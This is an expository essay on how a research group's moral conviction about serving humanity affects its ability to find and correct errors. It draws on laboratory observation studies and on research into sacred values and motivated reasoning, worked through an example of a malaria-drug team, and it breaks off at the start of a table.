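# How conviction of acting for humanity's good affects error correction inside research groups

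## How a research group finds and fixes its own mistakes

Error correction is the process by which a group finds, accepts and repairs its own mistakes. In a research group, a mistake may be a mislabelled sample, a bug in the analysis code, a theory that does not fit the data, or a whole project with the wrong goal. Outsiders catch some errors when they review a paper or try to repeat an experiment. But the group's members see the work first and usually know it best, so much of the correction depends on them.

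Many research groups also believe that their work serves humanity. People who look for cancer drugs tend to believe this, as do many who study the climate or build artificial intelligence. When sincere, this belief could make a group better or worse at correcting itself. Researchers who think lives depend on their results have a strong reason to get them right. But they also have a strong reason to want their existing results to be right, which can make it harder for them to correct mistakes.

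### Good aims, sincerity and accuracy

A good aim and a sincere belief in it do not guarantee accurate judgment about how to reach it. The chemist Linus Pauling had both. He believed that vitamin C could treat cancer, and when a widely publicized clinical trial found no benefit, he and a co-author published a mathematical model of what a sound cancer trial requires. Of thousands of trials, only one fell short of their standards, and it was the one that had most damaged his position. Mercier and Heintz (2013), who describe the case in *Scientists' Argumentative Reasoning*, doubt that an unbiased process could have produced that result. They also think Pauling was sincere, because his private behavior suggests that he believed in both the vitamin and the fairness of his model.

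Sincerity rules out fraud, but sincere researchers still make mistakes. The statistician Andrew Gelman gives a more ordinary example in *How scientists fool themselves*. He had missed a coding error because the results "seemed perfectly reasonable". If they had looked ridiculous, he would have searched for the bug. If people usually catch bugs this way, the mistakes most likely to go unnoticed are those that produce the results the group hoped for.

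### Five steps

Suppose a team is testing a cheap malaria drug, and a faulty freezer has spoiled some of the blood samples in a way that makes the drug look better than it is. The team has to go through five steps before it can correct the error.

1. Looking for a problem: someone has to check the samples even though the results look fine.
2. Weighing the evidence: whoever finds odd readings has to judge that they mean something.
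3. Telling others: she has to report them, perhaps a week before a funding deadline.
4. Being taken seriously: her colleagues, and above all the head of the laboratory, have to treat the report as possibly true.
5. Changing the work: the team has to rerun the samples or withdraw the result.

Suppose each of the five steps succeeds 90% of the time, given that the previous one did. The chances multiply, so the group fixes only about 59% of its errors (0.9^5 ≈ 0.59). If the rate for any one step falls to 60%, the group fixes only about 39%. Even if the other four steps were perfect, it would still fix only 60%.

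Suppose a second team goes through all five steps separately, also with a 39% chance of fixing an error. If the two teams fail independently, both miss the error 37% of the time (0.61 times 0.61), so at least one of them fixes it 63% of the time. But if they share a conviction that makes both dismiss the same evidence, they will tend to miss the same errors. In the extreme case, the second team adds nothing and the chance stays at 39%. Nobody has measured these rates in a real laboratory, so the arithmetic only shows how the steps combine.

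People can fail to look for a problem properly even when they have nothing at stake. In a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, participants learn that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a rule and must discover the rule by proposing other triples. As Dunbar and Klahr (2012) describe in *Scientific Thinking and Reasoning*, most people guess "even numbers increasing by two", test only triples that match their guess, such as 8, 10, 12, and announce that guess as the answer after hearing that these fit. The correct rule is any increasing numbers.

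This is confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already thinks, though outside this puzzle, testing the cases you expect to fit is often a sensible strategy. Scientists do no better at the puzzle than other people. Mercier and Heintz cite an experiment that compared physical scientists, psychologists and ministers of religion. Fewer than 40% of the scientists found the rule, and only the ministers seemed better able to question their own guesses. The experiment does not show how the ministers would do with a belief they cared about.

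### What Kevin Dunbar saw in working laboratories

Puzzles are very different from real research, which the psychologist Kevin Dunbar observed directly for a year, in 1991 and 1992, in three molecular biology laboratories and one immunology laboratory at a leading American university. He describes his method in *How scientists think* (1997). He interviewed a scientist before a weekly laboratory meeting about what the data meant, taped the meeting, and interviewed the scientist again afterwards. He had good reason to rely mainly on the tapes. In *"On-Line" Inductive Reasoning in Scientific Laboratories* (1997), he reported that even two days after a meeting, scientists had forgotten key parts of their own reasoning and were surprised by the transcripts. A group's own account of how it caught its last mistake therefore deserves some caution.

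In *Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind* (2004), Fugelsang, Stein and colleagues, including Dunbar, analyzed 12 of these meetings, four from each of three molecular biology laboratories. The scientists discussed 417 results, and 223 of them, just over half, contradicted their predictions. In 196 of these cases, the scientists first blamed the method, such as a wrong incubation temperature. In the other 27, or 12%, they looked to the theory for an explanation.

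The scientists ran follow-up experiments on 154 of the surprising results, and 84 of them occurred again. The scientists now offered a theoretical explanation for 51 of those 84 results, or 61%, but still blamed the method for the other 33.

Fugelsang and colleagues lean towards the view that the researchers were being sensible, not biased, when they first blamed the method for odd results. Experiments often go wrong, and a laboratory that rewrote its theory after every odd result would never keep one for long. Mercier and Heintz are more critical. They doubt that the tests were unreliable enough to justify blaming the method almost 90% of the time.

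Seventy of the 154 surprises that were followed up did not recur, so the scientists were often right to suspect the method. But 51 of the 154, a third, ended in a theoretical explanation, compared with 12% at first sight. This suggests that the scientists were somewhat too ready to blame the method at first, though the comparison is rough because they may have chosen to follow up the results that already looked most credible. They did not follow up another 69 surprises. Some of these were surely false, but if any were real, error correction stopped when the scientists weighed the evidence.

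People discount unwelcome data to some extent even when they have no cause or career at stake. In a second experiment, Fugelsang and colleagues showed 32 participants, one case at a time, how often happiness followed a red pill. When the participants had read that the pill worked by a mechanism with no link to mood, they at first gave little weight to strong evidence that it made people happy. By the fortieth case, most of that reluctance had gone. Any effect of conviction is in addition to this ordinary discounting.

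The immunology laboratory was different. Baker (1994) analyzed four of its meetings in *How Scientists Reason*, a master's thesis that Dunbar supervised, and found that both presenters and their colleagues reasoned more about unexpected findings than about expected ones. Dunbar counted 176 exchanges about unexpected findings and 23 about expected ones, with little attempt to explain the surprises away. Ten of the findings flatly contradicted what the scientists had expected, and eight of those prompted new hypotheses. The contrast with the later study deserves little weight, because Baker's analysis covers only four meetings of one laboratory and the researchers coded the talk differently, but it does suggest that explaining surprises away is not inevitable.

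Research groups seem to correct many of their mistakes through colleagues' challenges. At one talk in an HIV laboratory, a postdoctoral researcher drew 11 inferences from five sets of findings, and the others in the room limited, expanded, replaced or discarded seven of them. Dunbar saw the same sort of challenge in all four laboratories. Mercier and Heintz add that colleagues at the meetings tended to reject junior scientists' excuses for awkward data, while senior scientists went straight to alternative hypotheses, presumably because they had learned to expect the objection.

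Challenge from colleagues is not always enough to change a researcher's mind, though. The blog post *How real science labs work* (2014) quotes an earlier chapter in which Dunbar named three conditions for a substantial change of mind: the finding is surprising, the researcher believes that it is not an error, and colleagues dispute the researcher's interpretation. A researcher who is certain that the equipment is at fault does not meet the second condition.

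The colleagues also need to know different things. In laboratories whose members had similar backgrounds, the scientists responded to trouble by adjusting temperatures and concentrations to make the experiment work. Dunbar thought that such a group could draw on no more information than a single person when it looked for analogies to a problem. This is similar to having two checks that fail together. These scientists lacked a range of knowledge, but it does not follow that they needed a range of values. Dunbar describes the laboratories he studied as groups with shared goals and slightly different expertise, so colleagues can share a purpose and still challenge one another vigorously.

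A presenter's rank may also affect how a group discusses the work. *Distributed Reasoning* (Dama and Dunbar, 1996) compared three meetings at which a technician presented with three at which a graduate student did. The head of the laboratory had an important influence on the discussion of the students' work, while other members were more likely to contribute when a technician presented. Six meetings provide only a hint, but they suggest that who gets a hearing, and from whom, depends on more than the evidence.

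None of these studies measured how strongly the scientists believed they were doing good. Fugelsang and colleagues suggested that the strength of a person's belief might affect how readily they give it up, regardless of how plausible the belief is, but they did not test this.

### Moral conviction and two rival predictions

Psychologists use the term moral conviction for a person's sense that a particular view of theirs is based on right and wrong rather than taste or convention. *The Psychology of Moral Conviction* (Skitka, Hanson and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes this from simply holding a view strongly. People see their moral convictions as objectively and universally true, and neither authorities nor peers easily change their minds. Because the conviction is about a particular view, a researcher can be morally certain that the world should be rid of malaria without feeling that way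 about the drug she is testing. Errors are more likely to go uncorrected if she becomes morally certain about the drug too.

One way it could spread is through motivated reasoning, which is reasoning influenced by what a person wants to conclude as well as by the evidence. This is hard to distinguish from reasonable doubt, because anyone should be warier of a result that conflicts with a lot of earlier evidence. Mercier and Heintz describe how Michael Mahoney tried to separate the two. He asked psychologists to review a fake article whose results either supported or contradicted their own theories. The reviewers were harsher on the unwelcome results, which may have been reasonable. But they also gave lower marks to the way the article presented its data, which should not have depended on which theory the results supported.

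Much of the evidence on conviction comes from psychology experiments, where the size of a difference, called the effect size, is commonly measured by d. This is the difference between two group averages in standard deviations. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.5 means that a random member of the higher group scores higher than a random member of the lower group about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

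Researchers and journals are more likely to publish a study that finds an effect, so published effects are often larger than the true ones. Registered reports guard against this publication bias because peer reviewers assess the methods and the journal accepts the study before anyone collects the data, so null results get published too. When a registered report disagrees with an older, smaller experiment, the registered report usually deserves more weight.

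Some researchers predict that conviction closes minds. On this view, people who believe their project is saving lives find evidence against it harder to accept than a failed experiment on yeast, and colleagues who share the cause may not challenge them. Irving Janis's idea of groupthink, in which the pull toward agreement leads groups to make poor decisions, is a well-known version of this worry. Others predict that conviction gives people a reason to speak up. Somebody who cares about patients will put up with an awkward meeting or an angry boss to stop a bad drug from reaching them.

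Both predictions draw on the same trait. In *The Social and Political Implications of Moral Conviction*, Skitka calls the findings both "reassuring" and "terrifying". People with moral convictions resist authorities and majorities, which protects them against bad orders, but they are also unwilling to compromise. A scientist who will not defer to the head of her laboratory may also not listen to a colleague who has found a mistake in her work.

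The two predictions are mostly about different steps, so both could be true at once. The earlier example group, which succeeds 90% of the time at every step, fixes 59% of its errors. If conviction raises its success at telling others to 99% but lowers its success at weighing the evidence to 60%, the share of errors it fixes falls to 43%. An otherwise identical but timid group, whose members report only 40% of the problems they recognize, fixes 26% of its errors. If conviction raises their reporting to 90% and lowers their weighing of evidence to the same 60%, that share rises to 39%.

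## Questions that sacred values put off limits

In those calculations, conviction changed how people weighed evidence and whether they reported it, but they still looked for problems 90% of the time. Conviction may also stop people from looking. If team members feel that no decent person would ask whether their project does more harm than good, they are unlikely to find out whether it does.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock studies questions that people refuse to consider for moral reasons. His explanation starts with sacred values, which people refuse to trade for money or other ordinary goods. Fiske and Tetlock note in *Taboo Trade-offs* (1997) that people who are asked how much money their children are worth find the question offensive as well as confusing. Part of being a good parent is refusing to calculate an answer, so a parent who does has already let the child down, even if the answer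 is a billion dollars.

### Three kinds of forbidden thought

*The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) describes three kinds of thinking that people normally accept but forbid when a sacred value is involved. A taboo trade-off puts a price on something sacred, such as a vote or a child's life. A forbidden base rate is a statistic about a group, such as the crime rate of an ethnic minority, that people refuse to use when judging its members. A heretical counterfactual is a "what if" that makes a sacred story look like an accident, such as the suggestion that Jesus would have had a different personality if Joseph had left Mary.

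In the first of five experiments, Tetlock and colleagues recruited 127 undergraduates from campus political groups and identified 90 as clear libertarians, liberals, conservatives or Marxists. The students judged ordinary purchases, such as a house or a lawyer's services, and taboo ones, such as votes, human organs and the right to adopt an orphan. They rated how angry each deal made them, how cruel or crazy someone who would allow it must be, and whether they would be "deeply insulted" if somebody asked their views on it in conversation. On a combined outrage scale from 1 to 7, the taboo deals averaged 4.48 and the ordinary ones 2.68. The libertarians hardly minded either kind, so what counts as taboo depends on the community.

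Tetlock also predicted that merely thinking about a taboo deal would make people feel tainted and eager to reaffirm their values, which he calls moral cleansing. The researchers asked the students how willing they were to campaign against a fictitious ballot measure that would legalize the sale of adoption rights. Liberals averaged 5.68 out of 7 if they had just judged the taboo deals and 4.35 if they had not. Conservatives averaged 5.46 and 4.48, while the order made no difference to libertarians or Marxists. These ratings measure stated willingness rather than actual volunteering. Tetlock and colleagues also acknowledge that reading about such deals may simply have made the ballot measure seem like a more serious threat.

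The second experiment is more relevant to research groups because it tested how people treat someone who takes a forbidden question seriously. The 228 participants read about Robert, a hospital manager. In one version, he could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old called Johnny or on hospital needs such as equipment and salaries. People wanted Robert to save Johnny, but they were more outraged when he did so after long thought (an average of 3.43) than when he decided quickly (1.51).

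In the other version, Robert had to choose which of two dying boys would get the only liver. Tetlock and colleagues call this a tragic trade-off because it sets one sacred value against another. People were less outraged when he thought for a long time (3.18 on average) than when he decided quickly (4.37). They approved of careful thought when the choice was between two children's lives, but not when it was between a child's life and money.

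The third experiment showed that people can refuse to use a statistic without disputing it. In it, 199 undergraduates judged an insurance executive who was deciding whether to cover six towns, three of which had far more fires and break-ins. When students with liberal views on race learned that 85% of the people in the risky towns were Black, they agreed more strongly than any other group that everyone should pay the same price. They were no more likely than others to challenge the figures, but said it would be wrong to use them even if they were true. This differs from motivated reasoning. A researcher could likewise accept that a worrying statistic was accurate and still refuse to consider what it meant for her project.

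In the fourth experiment, participants set insurance prices and only then learned that the high-risk areas were mostly Black. Twenty-seven of 52 liberals lowered their price, compared with 2 of 48 conservatives. Liberals who had unknowingly used the forbidden statistic also expressed more interest in events such as a rally for racial equality. In the fifth experiment, 225 undergraduates judged what-ifs about the life of Jesus. Christian fundamentalists rejected them most firmly and reported the most anger, but they did not especially object to the same reasoning about ordinary people.

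These results need some caution. A few of the groups were very small, with 12 libertarians and 14 Marxists, and direct replications seem to be rare. The participants were mostly students judging invented cases. The closest evidence on professionals comes from Tetlock (1998), who found that experts rejected what-ifs that undermined their preferred view of history, though they may not have held that view as a sacred value.

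### Why people might avoid the calculation

The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole offer an explanation in *Identity, Morals, and Taboos* (2011). In their model, people are unsure how much they care about something and later infer it from what they remember doing. They also enjoy believing that they have invested in something of great value, such as a marriage, a faith or a career.

Suppose someone can find out what price she could get for something she holds sacred. A person who would refuse any offer has no use for this information, so if she looks, she will later remember herself as someone who considered selling. Looking could help her make a better decision, but it also weakens her belief in her own devotion. If the harm to that belief outweighs the benefit to her decision, she will prefer not to know the price.

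Suppose a scientist thinks there is a 10% chance that a hard look at her project would lead her to a much better one, which she values at 20 points. Looking is then worth 2 points on average. She will look if the damage to her belief in her own devotion amounts to 1 point, but not if it amounts to 3. The more of her life she has put into the project, the more she values that belief, and so the more she has to lose by looking. The people who have put the most into a project, who often know it best, may therefore be the least willing to question it.

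Hanselmann and Tanner (2008), in *Taboos and conflicts in decision making*, add that sacred values can make decisions easier by ruling out trade-offs from the start. That gives people another reason to avoid the question.

Bénabou and Tirole's argument is hard to apply to research, though. A loving parent has no use for the price of her child, but a scientist devoted to malaria patients needs to know whether her drug harms them. Checking looks disloyal only if she or her colleagues equate devotion to the drug with devotion to the patients. The model is also theoretical, and Bénabou and Tirole built it partly to explain results like Tetlock's, so those results cannot count as independent evidence for it.

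### Amounts and offers

In *Protected Values*, Baron and Spranca (1997) use the term "protected values" for values that resist trade-offs. They propose that these values come from rules about what a person may do, not just from concern about the results. Someone with a rule against destroying old forests may think it just as bad to destroy a small one as a large one. In five studies, people tended to show this insensitivity to quantity for values they refused to trade. They were angry at the thought of trading these values and tended to deny that such trade-offs were ever necessary.

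Insensitivity to quantity would seriously handicap a research group, because judging whether a project does more harm than good requires comparing how much it does of each. But the finding seems to depend on how researchers test for it. In *Are Morally Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of Their Choices?*, Bartels and Medin (2007) replicated it with one method and found with another that people with protected values were more sensitive to quantity.

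The denial may be the bigger problem, because people who think their cause never conflicts with anything else have no reason to check whether it does. In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, Baron and Leshner (2000) asked people to imagine being president and having to choose between cuts to two government programs. When both programs involved protected values, participants said in 23% of cases that such choices could always be avoided, compared with 12% when neither did.

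Offering people something in return for compromising a sacred value can make things worse. In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) surveyed 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students about hypothetical peace deals. All of them opposed the compromises in these deals, but only some were absolutists, who said no benefit to their people could ever justify such a compromise. Absolutists made up 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and more than 80% of the refugees.

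In one deal, Israel would give up 99% of the West Bank. Some settlers read a version that added $1 billion a year from the United States for 100 years. In another version, the Palestinians would give up their claim to a right of return, which was sacred to them. The money softened opposition among settlers who were not absolutists, but it made the absolutists angrier and more supportive of violence. A symbolic concession from the other side had the opposite effect on absolutists, and among settlers it cut the odds of intense support for violence by about three-quarters.

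If research teams react similarly, a devoted team may respond worse to a proposed review of its project if the manager says the review could save money. But peace deals are very different from project reviews, and the non-absolutists' reaction shows that strong opposition alone does not produce the backlash.

### How easily protected values give way

Protected values are less absolute than people claim. Baron and Leshner read 50 students a list of 13 actions, such as cutting down an old-growth forest or electing a politician who had made racist comments. On average, students called 57% of them unacceptable no matter how great the benefits. The researchers then asked the students to think of benefits that would make these actions acceptable. The students could do so in about half of the cases, but they withdrew only 10% of their original answers.

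A later experiment with 63 people online found a larger effect. Some participants tried to think of counterexamples for half of the items, and the share of those items that they called unacceptable at any price fell from 48% to 34%. The share for the other half hardly changed, from 46% to 47%. So participants stopped treating about three in ten of the challenged values as sacred.

People also made exceptions for small risks. In another experiment, 49 people decided whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat. Even when they had said that no harm was acceptable, they approved it 43% of the time if the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was one in ten million. If the chance of harm was one in ten, they approved it only 7.5% of the time. Baron and Leshner describe protected values as "strong opinions, weakly held".

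The most important result for a research group may be that the unchallenged items did not change. People did not seem to look for exceptions until someone asked them to, and thinking about one value did not make them reconsider another. A general talk about open-mindedness would therefore probably do little to remove a taboo on a particular question, and someone would have to ask the question itself.

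Ginges and colleagues object that people give way easily in such experiments because the scenarios are unrealistic. Atran and Axelrod add in *Reframing Sacred Values* (2008) that much of this research relies on American college students who volunteered. Both points are fair, but the studies also measured different things. Baron and Leshner invited people to reconsider their own views, while Ginges and colleagues asked them to react to a deal with an enemy. A scientist whose colleague questions her project has more at stake than the students did, but unlike the people in the Ginges study, she is dealing with someone on her own side. None of these studies tested research teams, though some charity staff do describe their cause as sacred.

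### When the question becomes an insult

Suppose the malaria team from the earlier example has dealt with its freezer, and clinics now give its cheap drug to thousands of children. An epidemiologist on the team notices that clinics that stock the new drug stop ordering an older one, which works better in severe cases. She thinks there is a 10% chance that the switch causes a net increase of 100 child deaths a year. A review would take her two weeks. If it has an 80% chance of detecting a real problem, and the team would then withdraw the drug, the review would save eight children a year on average (0.1 × 0.8 × 100), which is clearly worth two weeks of her time.

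She raises it at the weekly meeting. A colleague who left a better-paid job to join the project asks whether she really thinks they are hurting children. Nobody discusses her estimate. Her colleagues will probably forget the subject if she drops it now, but they may think less of her if she spends two weeks on it, even if she concludes that the drug is fine, just as Tetlock's participants thought less of Robert. So she drops it, even though everyone involved is sincere and nobody has hidden anything. The team spends the rest of the meeting planning an extra trip to the clinics.

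The same team may be very good at catching coding errors and spoiled samples, since these do not call the cause into question. Suppose it fixes 59% of its ordinary errors, like the earlier example group, but looks for errors that could mean the whole project is a mistake only 30% of the time instead of 90%. It then fixes only about 20% of those errors. An outsider who checked its code would conclude, mostly correctly, that the group was careful.

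The epidemiologist might do better to ask which of the two drugs saves more children. She would need the same data, but her colleagues might see the choice as a tragic trade-off, which people think deserves careful thought.

What the team holds sacred also matters. Ritov and Baron (1999), in *Protected values and omission bias*, found that people with protected values were especially averse to causing harm by acting rather than by failing to act. That could make a team reluctant to withdraw a drug that helps some children. But Tanner and Medin (2004), in *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, found that in environmental scenarios such people more often felt a duty to act than a duty to refrain. If the team held its patients' safety sacred rather than its drug, its members might be offended to learn that nobody had checked.

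## How moral conviction changes the weighing of evidence

Suppose the malaria team's epidemiologist does her review after all, and finds that child deaths have risen in clinics that stock the new drug. The team must now decide how much this should change its mind, which is the second of the five steps. Colleagues who feel strongly about the drug may look harder for flaws in her figures than they would if the news were good. But they may also have good reason to doubt her findings, because earlier trials found that the drug works. These two reactions look much the same from the outside, and they are hard to tell apart in much of the research on conviction and evidence.

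### How psychologists measure moral conviction

Skitka and colleagues measure moral conviction by asking people about it. The usual questions include how far someone's feelings about an issue are "connected to your core moral beliefs or convictions", answered on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very much). The researchers don't decide in advance which issues are moral, because people differ. One person may see abortion as a matter of right and wrong, another may follow her church's teaching, and a third may just want to have the option.

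People can hold a strong attitude without seeing it as a moral matter. An engineer may be certain that one brand of freezer is the best, care a lot about it and never change her mind, yet not think it wrong for a laboratory to buy another brand. Skitka and colleagues therefore excluded from their review any study that measured an attitude's importance instead of moral conviction. Importance and moral conviction are sometimes even related in opposite directions to other variables.

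The review cites a 2020 analysis by Morgan and Skitka of more than 4,600 responses on 21 issues. The correlation between moral conviction and seeing one's position as objectively true was 0.50, so each accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the other. Conviction still predicted perceived objectivity after the researchers controlled for attitude strength. Someone who regards "this drug saves children" as a plain fact will tend to assume that a study contradicting it contains an error.

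These are self-reports, and researchers can't assign convictions to people at random, so people with stronger convictions may also differ in other ways, such as knowing more about the issue. For the malaria team, the questions would have to be about the drug, not the disease.

### Grading a study by its conclusion

Biased assimilation is the tendency to rate evidence more highly when it supports what one already thinks. *I Am Right, You Are Wrong* compared 397 people who believed that violent video games have effects with 265 who were skeptical. Both groups read about a study that found an effect and a study that found none, and rated how convincing and replicable each one was. On average, the believers rated the study that found an effect 4.71 and the other 3.21, while the skeptics rated them 3.36 and 4.15.

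*Seeing the same evidence differently* (2026), published in *Political Psychology*, used a two-wave survey experiment with American adults to test whether moral conviction increases biased assimilation, the tendency to rate evidence more highly when it agrees with one's views. Biased assimilation was strongest for attitudes held with strong moral conviction. The more people moralized an issue, the more highly they rated science and expert advice that agreed with them. There was little sign that this changed their attitudes to science or scientists in general.

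Conviction affects people at least partly by making them lenient toward welcome evidence, such as the malaria team's spoiled samples. A team that treated all bad news fairly could still have missed that those samples were spoiled.

Bayes (2023), in the dissertation *The Role of Moral Conviction in Shaping Public Attitudes About Science*, studied views on climate change, labels for genetically modified food and gene editing. People with strong moral convictions were more critical of evidence against their position and of people who disagreed with them, but the evidence could still persuade them. A scientist who harshly criticizes an unwelcome report in a meeting may therefore still become less sure of her position because of it.

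Conviction can also make people better judges of some evidence. In *Misreading the data*, Dolan (2024) describes a study in which people strongly committed to gender equality were more likely to trust rigorous research that found bias against women, but the same commitment led them to infer discrimination when the evidence pointed the other way. A team with strong convictions about patient safety might similarly take a sound warning seriously but also see harm that isn't there. That may be worthwhile for a team whose main risk is overlooking harm.

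People judge the person presenting evidence in a similar way. In *Politics matter more than credentials in laypeople's judgments of expertise*, whether an expert agreed with participants about abortion affected their trust in the expert and their sense of the expert's credibility more than twice as much as whether the expert had a relevant academic background. They trusted an inexperienced mechanical engineer who agreed with them more than a better-qualified expert who did not. Members of a research group know one another's work much better than those participants knew the experts, so credentials and track record should count for more, but it would probably still help the epidemiologist to have someone known to strongly favor the drug present her figures.

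### Beliefs that seem to need less evidence

Psychologists have usually assumed that people want to be objective and are biased only because they don't notice their bias. If so, pointing it out should help. *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief* (Cusimano and Lombrozo, 2020) tested whether people actually disapprove of biased reasoning.

In the first experiment, 839 Americans each read one of six stories. In one, Adam hears that campus police have found cocaine in the room of his childhood friend John. John says it isn't his and asks Adam to trust him, but nobody shares the room and people have seen John with drug dealers. Participants estimated what a perfectly detached AI with all of Adam's information would conclude about John's innocence, then said what Adam ought to believe.

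Across the six stories, participants on average put the accurate probability of the hopeful answer at 31%, but thought the main character ought to put it at 41%. Of the participants, 53% recommended more optimism than they considered accurate. The gap was largest for a newly married man who learns that 70% of marriages like his end in divorce. Participants put his chance of staying married at 49% but thought he ought to believe it was 68%.

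One could defend such a recommendation by arguing that a morally good belief needs less evidence, or that its goodness is a reason to hold it regardless of the evidence. Cusimano and Lombrozo found some support for both arguments. On average, participants said the evidence allowed an estimate as high as 50% for the AI and 54% for the main character. They set the lowest permissible estimate at 19% for both, so they gave the character more leeway only toward optimism. And 17% of participants recommended a belief more optimistic than any they had called consistent with the evidence.

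The second experiment, with 1,021 people, compared two characters who had shared everything they knew, so their evidence was identical. In John's story, these were Adam, who was close to John, and Jasmine, who had drifted out of touch with him and merely preferred to think him innocent. When both characters reached the hopeful conclusion, participants rated the close friend or relative's evidence as better (3.87 out of 7, against 3.37 for the more distant character). When both reached the gloomy conclusion, participants rated the close character's evidence as slightly worse (4.36 against 4.52).

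These stories are mostly about loyalty to people, but scientists feel loyalty at work too. A scientist who hears that a friend's data look wrong is in roughly Adam's position. A team that has spent years on a project may feel that it owes the project some faith, much as a husband may feel he owes it to his marriage. Optimism might help a marriage last, but it doesn't affect whether a drug works.

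Cusimano and Lombrozo (2023), in *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning*, asked samples of 122 and 225 people about their own beliefs on claims such as "God exists" and "genetically modified foods are safe to eat". When participants thought their evidence did not favor a claim, they still believed it 17% of the time. For the fifth of beliefs that they considered most morally valuable, the figure was 43%, and they generally felt justified. When participants in the larger sample divided up their reasons for a belief, they still gave the most credit to evidence, at 59%, compared with 16% for moral benefits.

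The next study is closer to what happens in a research group, because participants judged scientific work. Cusimano and Lombrozo used two real studies from the 1990s of restaurant tipping in Houston, which had very similar methods. One found that white customers tipped more than ethnic minorities, and the other found no difference. The researchers described one study's methods to 1,070 people and also told some of them the results.

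Participants who learned that the first study had found a racial difference rated its quality at 3.49 out of 7, compared with 3.84 among those who knew only its methods and goals, a small effect (d of about 0.24). Ratings of the other study barely differed (3.65 and 3.63). Participants who had read about the racial difference were also the most likely to say their concern about disrespect had influenced them. Across all groups, 74% thought this concern had influenced them by the right amount.

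If that attitude carries over to research groups, training people to notice their own biases will help less than one might hope. A scientist who gives her life-saving project the benefit of the doubt may know she is doing so and think a decent person would do the same.

Scientists may have stricter standards than the general public, however, and some people feel that ignoring evidence is itself immoral. *Moralized Rationality* found that people who felt this way were more willing to contribute to a charity that fights irrational beliefs. A research group could feel this strongly about its own methods, which ought to help it correct errors. But the same research linked moral motivation to intolerance, and people find it much easier to be indignant about others' irrationality than to notice their own.

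### Bias or different starting beliefs

The believers and skeptics in the video-game study started with different beliefs, so, like Mahoney's reviewers, they may have had some reason to judge the results that surprised them more harshly. On this rival explanation, many supposed demonstrations of bias show only that people held different beliefs before they saw the new evidence.

Critics have made this objection to research on political bias. Ditto, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan*, combined 51 experiments with more than 18,000 participants and found that liberals and conservatives alike judged information by whether it suited their side. In a reply to critics, Ditto (2019) said that the team had selected the studies least open to the rival explanation. Ditto also argued that most scientists and laypeople regard these studies as evidence of bias. This second argument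 isn't very persuasive, since the critics think most people are misreading the studies.

A better approach is to study people who want one outcome but expect another. Tappin, van der Leer and McKay (2017), in *The Heart Trumps the Head*, did this before the 2016 American presidential election, when many Trump supporters expected Clinton to win. They recruited 900 people, about half of whom expected the candidate they opposed to win. Each person predicted the winner, read about polls that favored one candidate, and then predicted the winner again. The 811 people who remained after exclusions shifted their predictions further toward the polls when the polls favored the candidate they wanted, whoever they had first expected to win.

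People changed their confidence more when the polls contradicted their expectations than when the polls confirmed them, largely because many were already so confident that confirming polls couldn't raise their confidence much. Among the 370 less confident participants, the median shift was 3.08 points for desirable news and 0.71 for undesirable news, on a confidence scale of 0 to 50. Whether the news matched their expectations made little difference (1.78 points when it did, 2.01 when it didn't).

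This looks like good evidence that desires matter, though Trump supporters may also have had different prior beliefs about whether pollsters were honest. Tappin's thesis, *The Intersection of Moral Psychology & Belief Formation*, is more cautious than the title of the election paper. It calls the evidence that desires bias beliefs "relatively undiagnostic" and argues that nobody should diagnose bias without a clear standard of what an unbiased person would have done.

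*Of preferences and priors* reports four studies, with 4,010 participants in total, in which some people rated the quality of politically relevant research before they knew whether its results suited their side, and others rated it afterwards. The blind ratings served as a benchmark for what the methods alone deserved. The ratings of people who knew the results departed from that benchmark, and preferences and prior beliefs contributed independently. Surveys measure prior beliefs imperfectly, so some of the apparent effect of preferences may come from beliefs that the survey missed.

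Other researchers have tested how people judge morally offensive findings. In *Explanatory Judgment, Moral Offense and Value-Free Science*, 101 participants gave offensive studies lower marks than neutral ones on all five questions. The effects were small to medium (d between 0.22 and 0.38). On whether the study was well conducted, for example, offensive studies averaged 3.36 and neutral ones 3.76. The effect remained when the researchers controlled for how believable the hypothesis had seemed beforehand, and when they paid people to be accurate.

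The results of the tipping studies are the hardest to explain by prior beliefs. Before reading anything, the 700 participants in Cusimano and Lombrozo's third study leaned slightly toward guessing that Black customers tipped less. On prior beliefs alone, they should have found a study that reported a difference at least as believable as one that found none. Yet 53% accepted the conclusion that there was a difference, while 70% accepted the conclusion that there was none. Those who rejected the unwelcome finding attributed about as much moral bias to themselves as to other participants, though people usually think others are more biased than they are.

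These results suggest that moral concerns affect how people weigh evidence, independently of their prior beliefs, but that the effect on an average person is fairly small. None of the participants had spent ten years on the claim they were judging, as a scientist might have. Such long experience could make the effect much larger in a research group, or it could mean that a scientist's prior beliefs deserve more weight than a layperson's.

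### How a small discount can reverse a decision

Even a moderate bias can matter a great deal when a decision is close. Suppose the malaria drug is dangerous for children with a rare blood disorder, so clinics use a quick test to screen them out. The team is 95% sure that the screening works. It then audits some clinics and gets a result that is ten times as likely if the screening fails as if it works.

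Bayes' rule gives the correct way to combine prior confidence with new evidence. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. The team's 95% confidence that the screening works is equivalent to odds of 19 to 1. The likelihood ratio is 1 to 10, so the new odds are 1.9 to 1, and the team should now be about 66% sure.

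Now suppose the team counts the audit at half strength, so that two such audits would move it as far as one should. This means using the square root of the likelihood ratio, which is about 3.16 instead of 10. Dividing 19 by 3.16 gives odds of about 6 to 1, so the team is still 86% sure.

Whether this matters depends on how much harm each mistake does. Suppose that stopping the program when the screening works does 1 unit of harm, because children go without a useful drug for a while, and that relying on the screening when it doesn't work does 4. If *p* is the probability that the screening works, the expected harm is 4 × (1 − *p*) from relying on it and *p* from stopping. The two are equal when *p* is 0.8, so the team should carry on only if it is more than 80% sure that the screening works.

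| How the team treats the audit | Confidence in the screening | Expected cost of relying on it | Expected cost of stopping | Decision |
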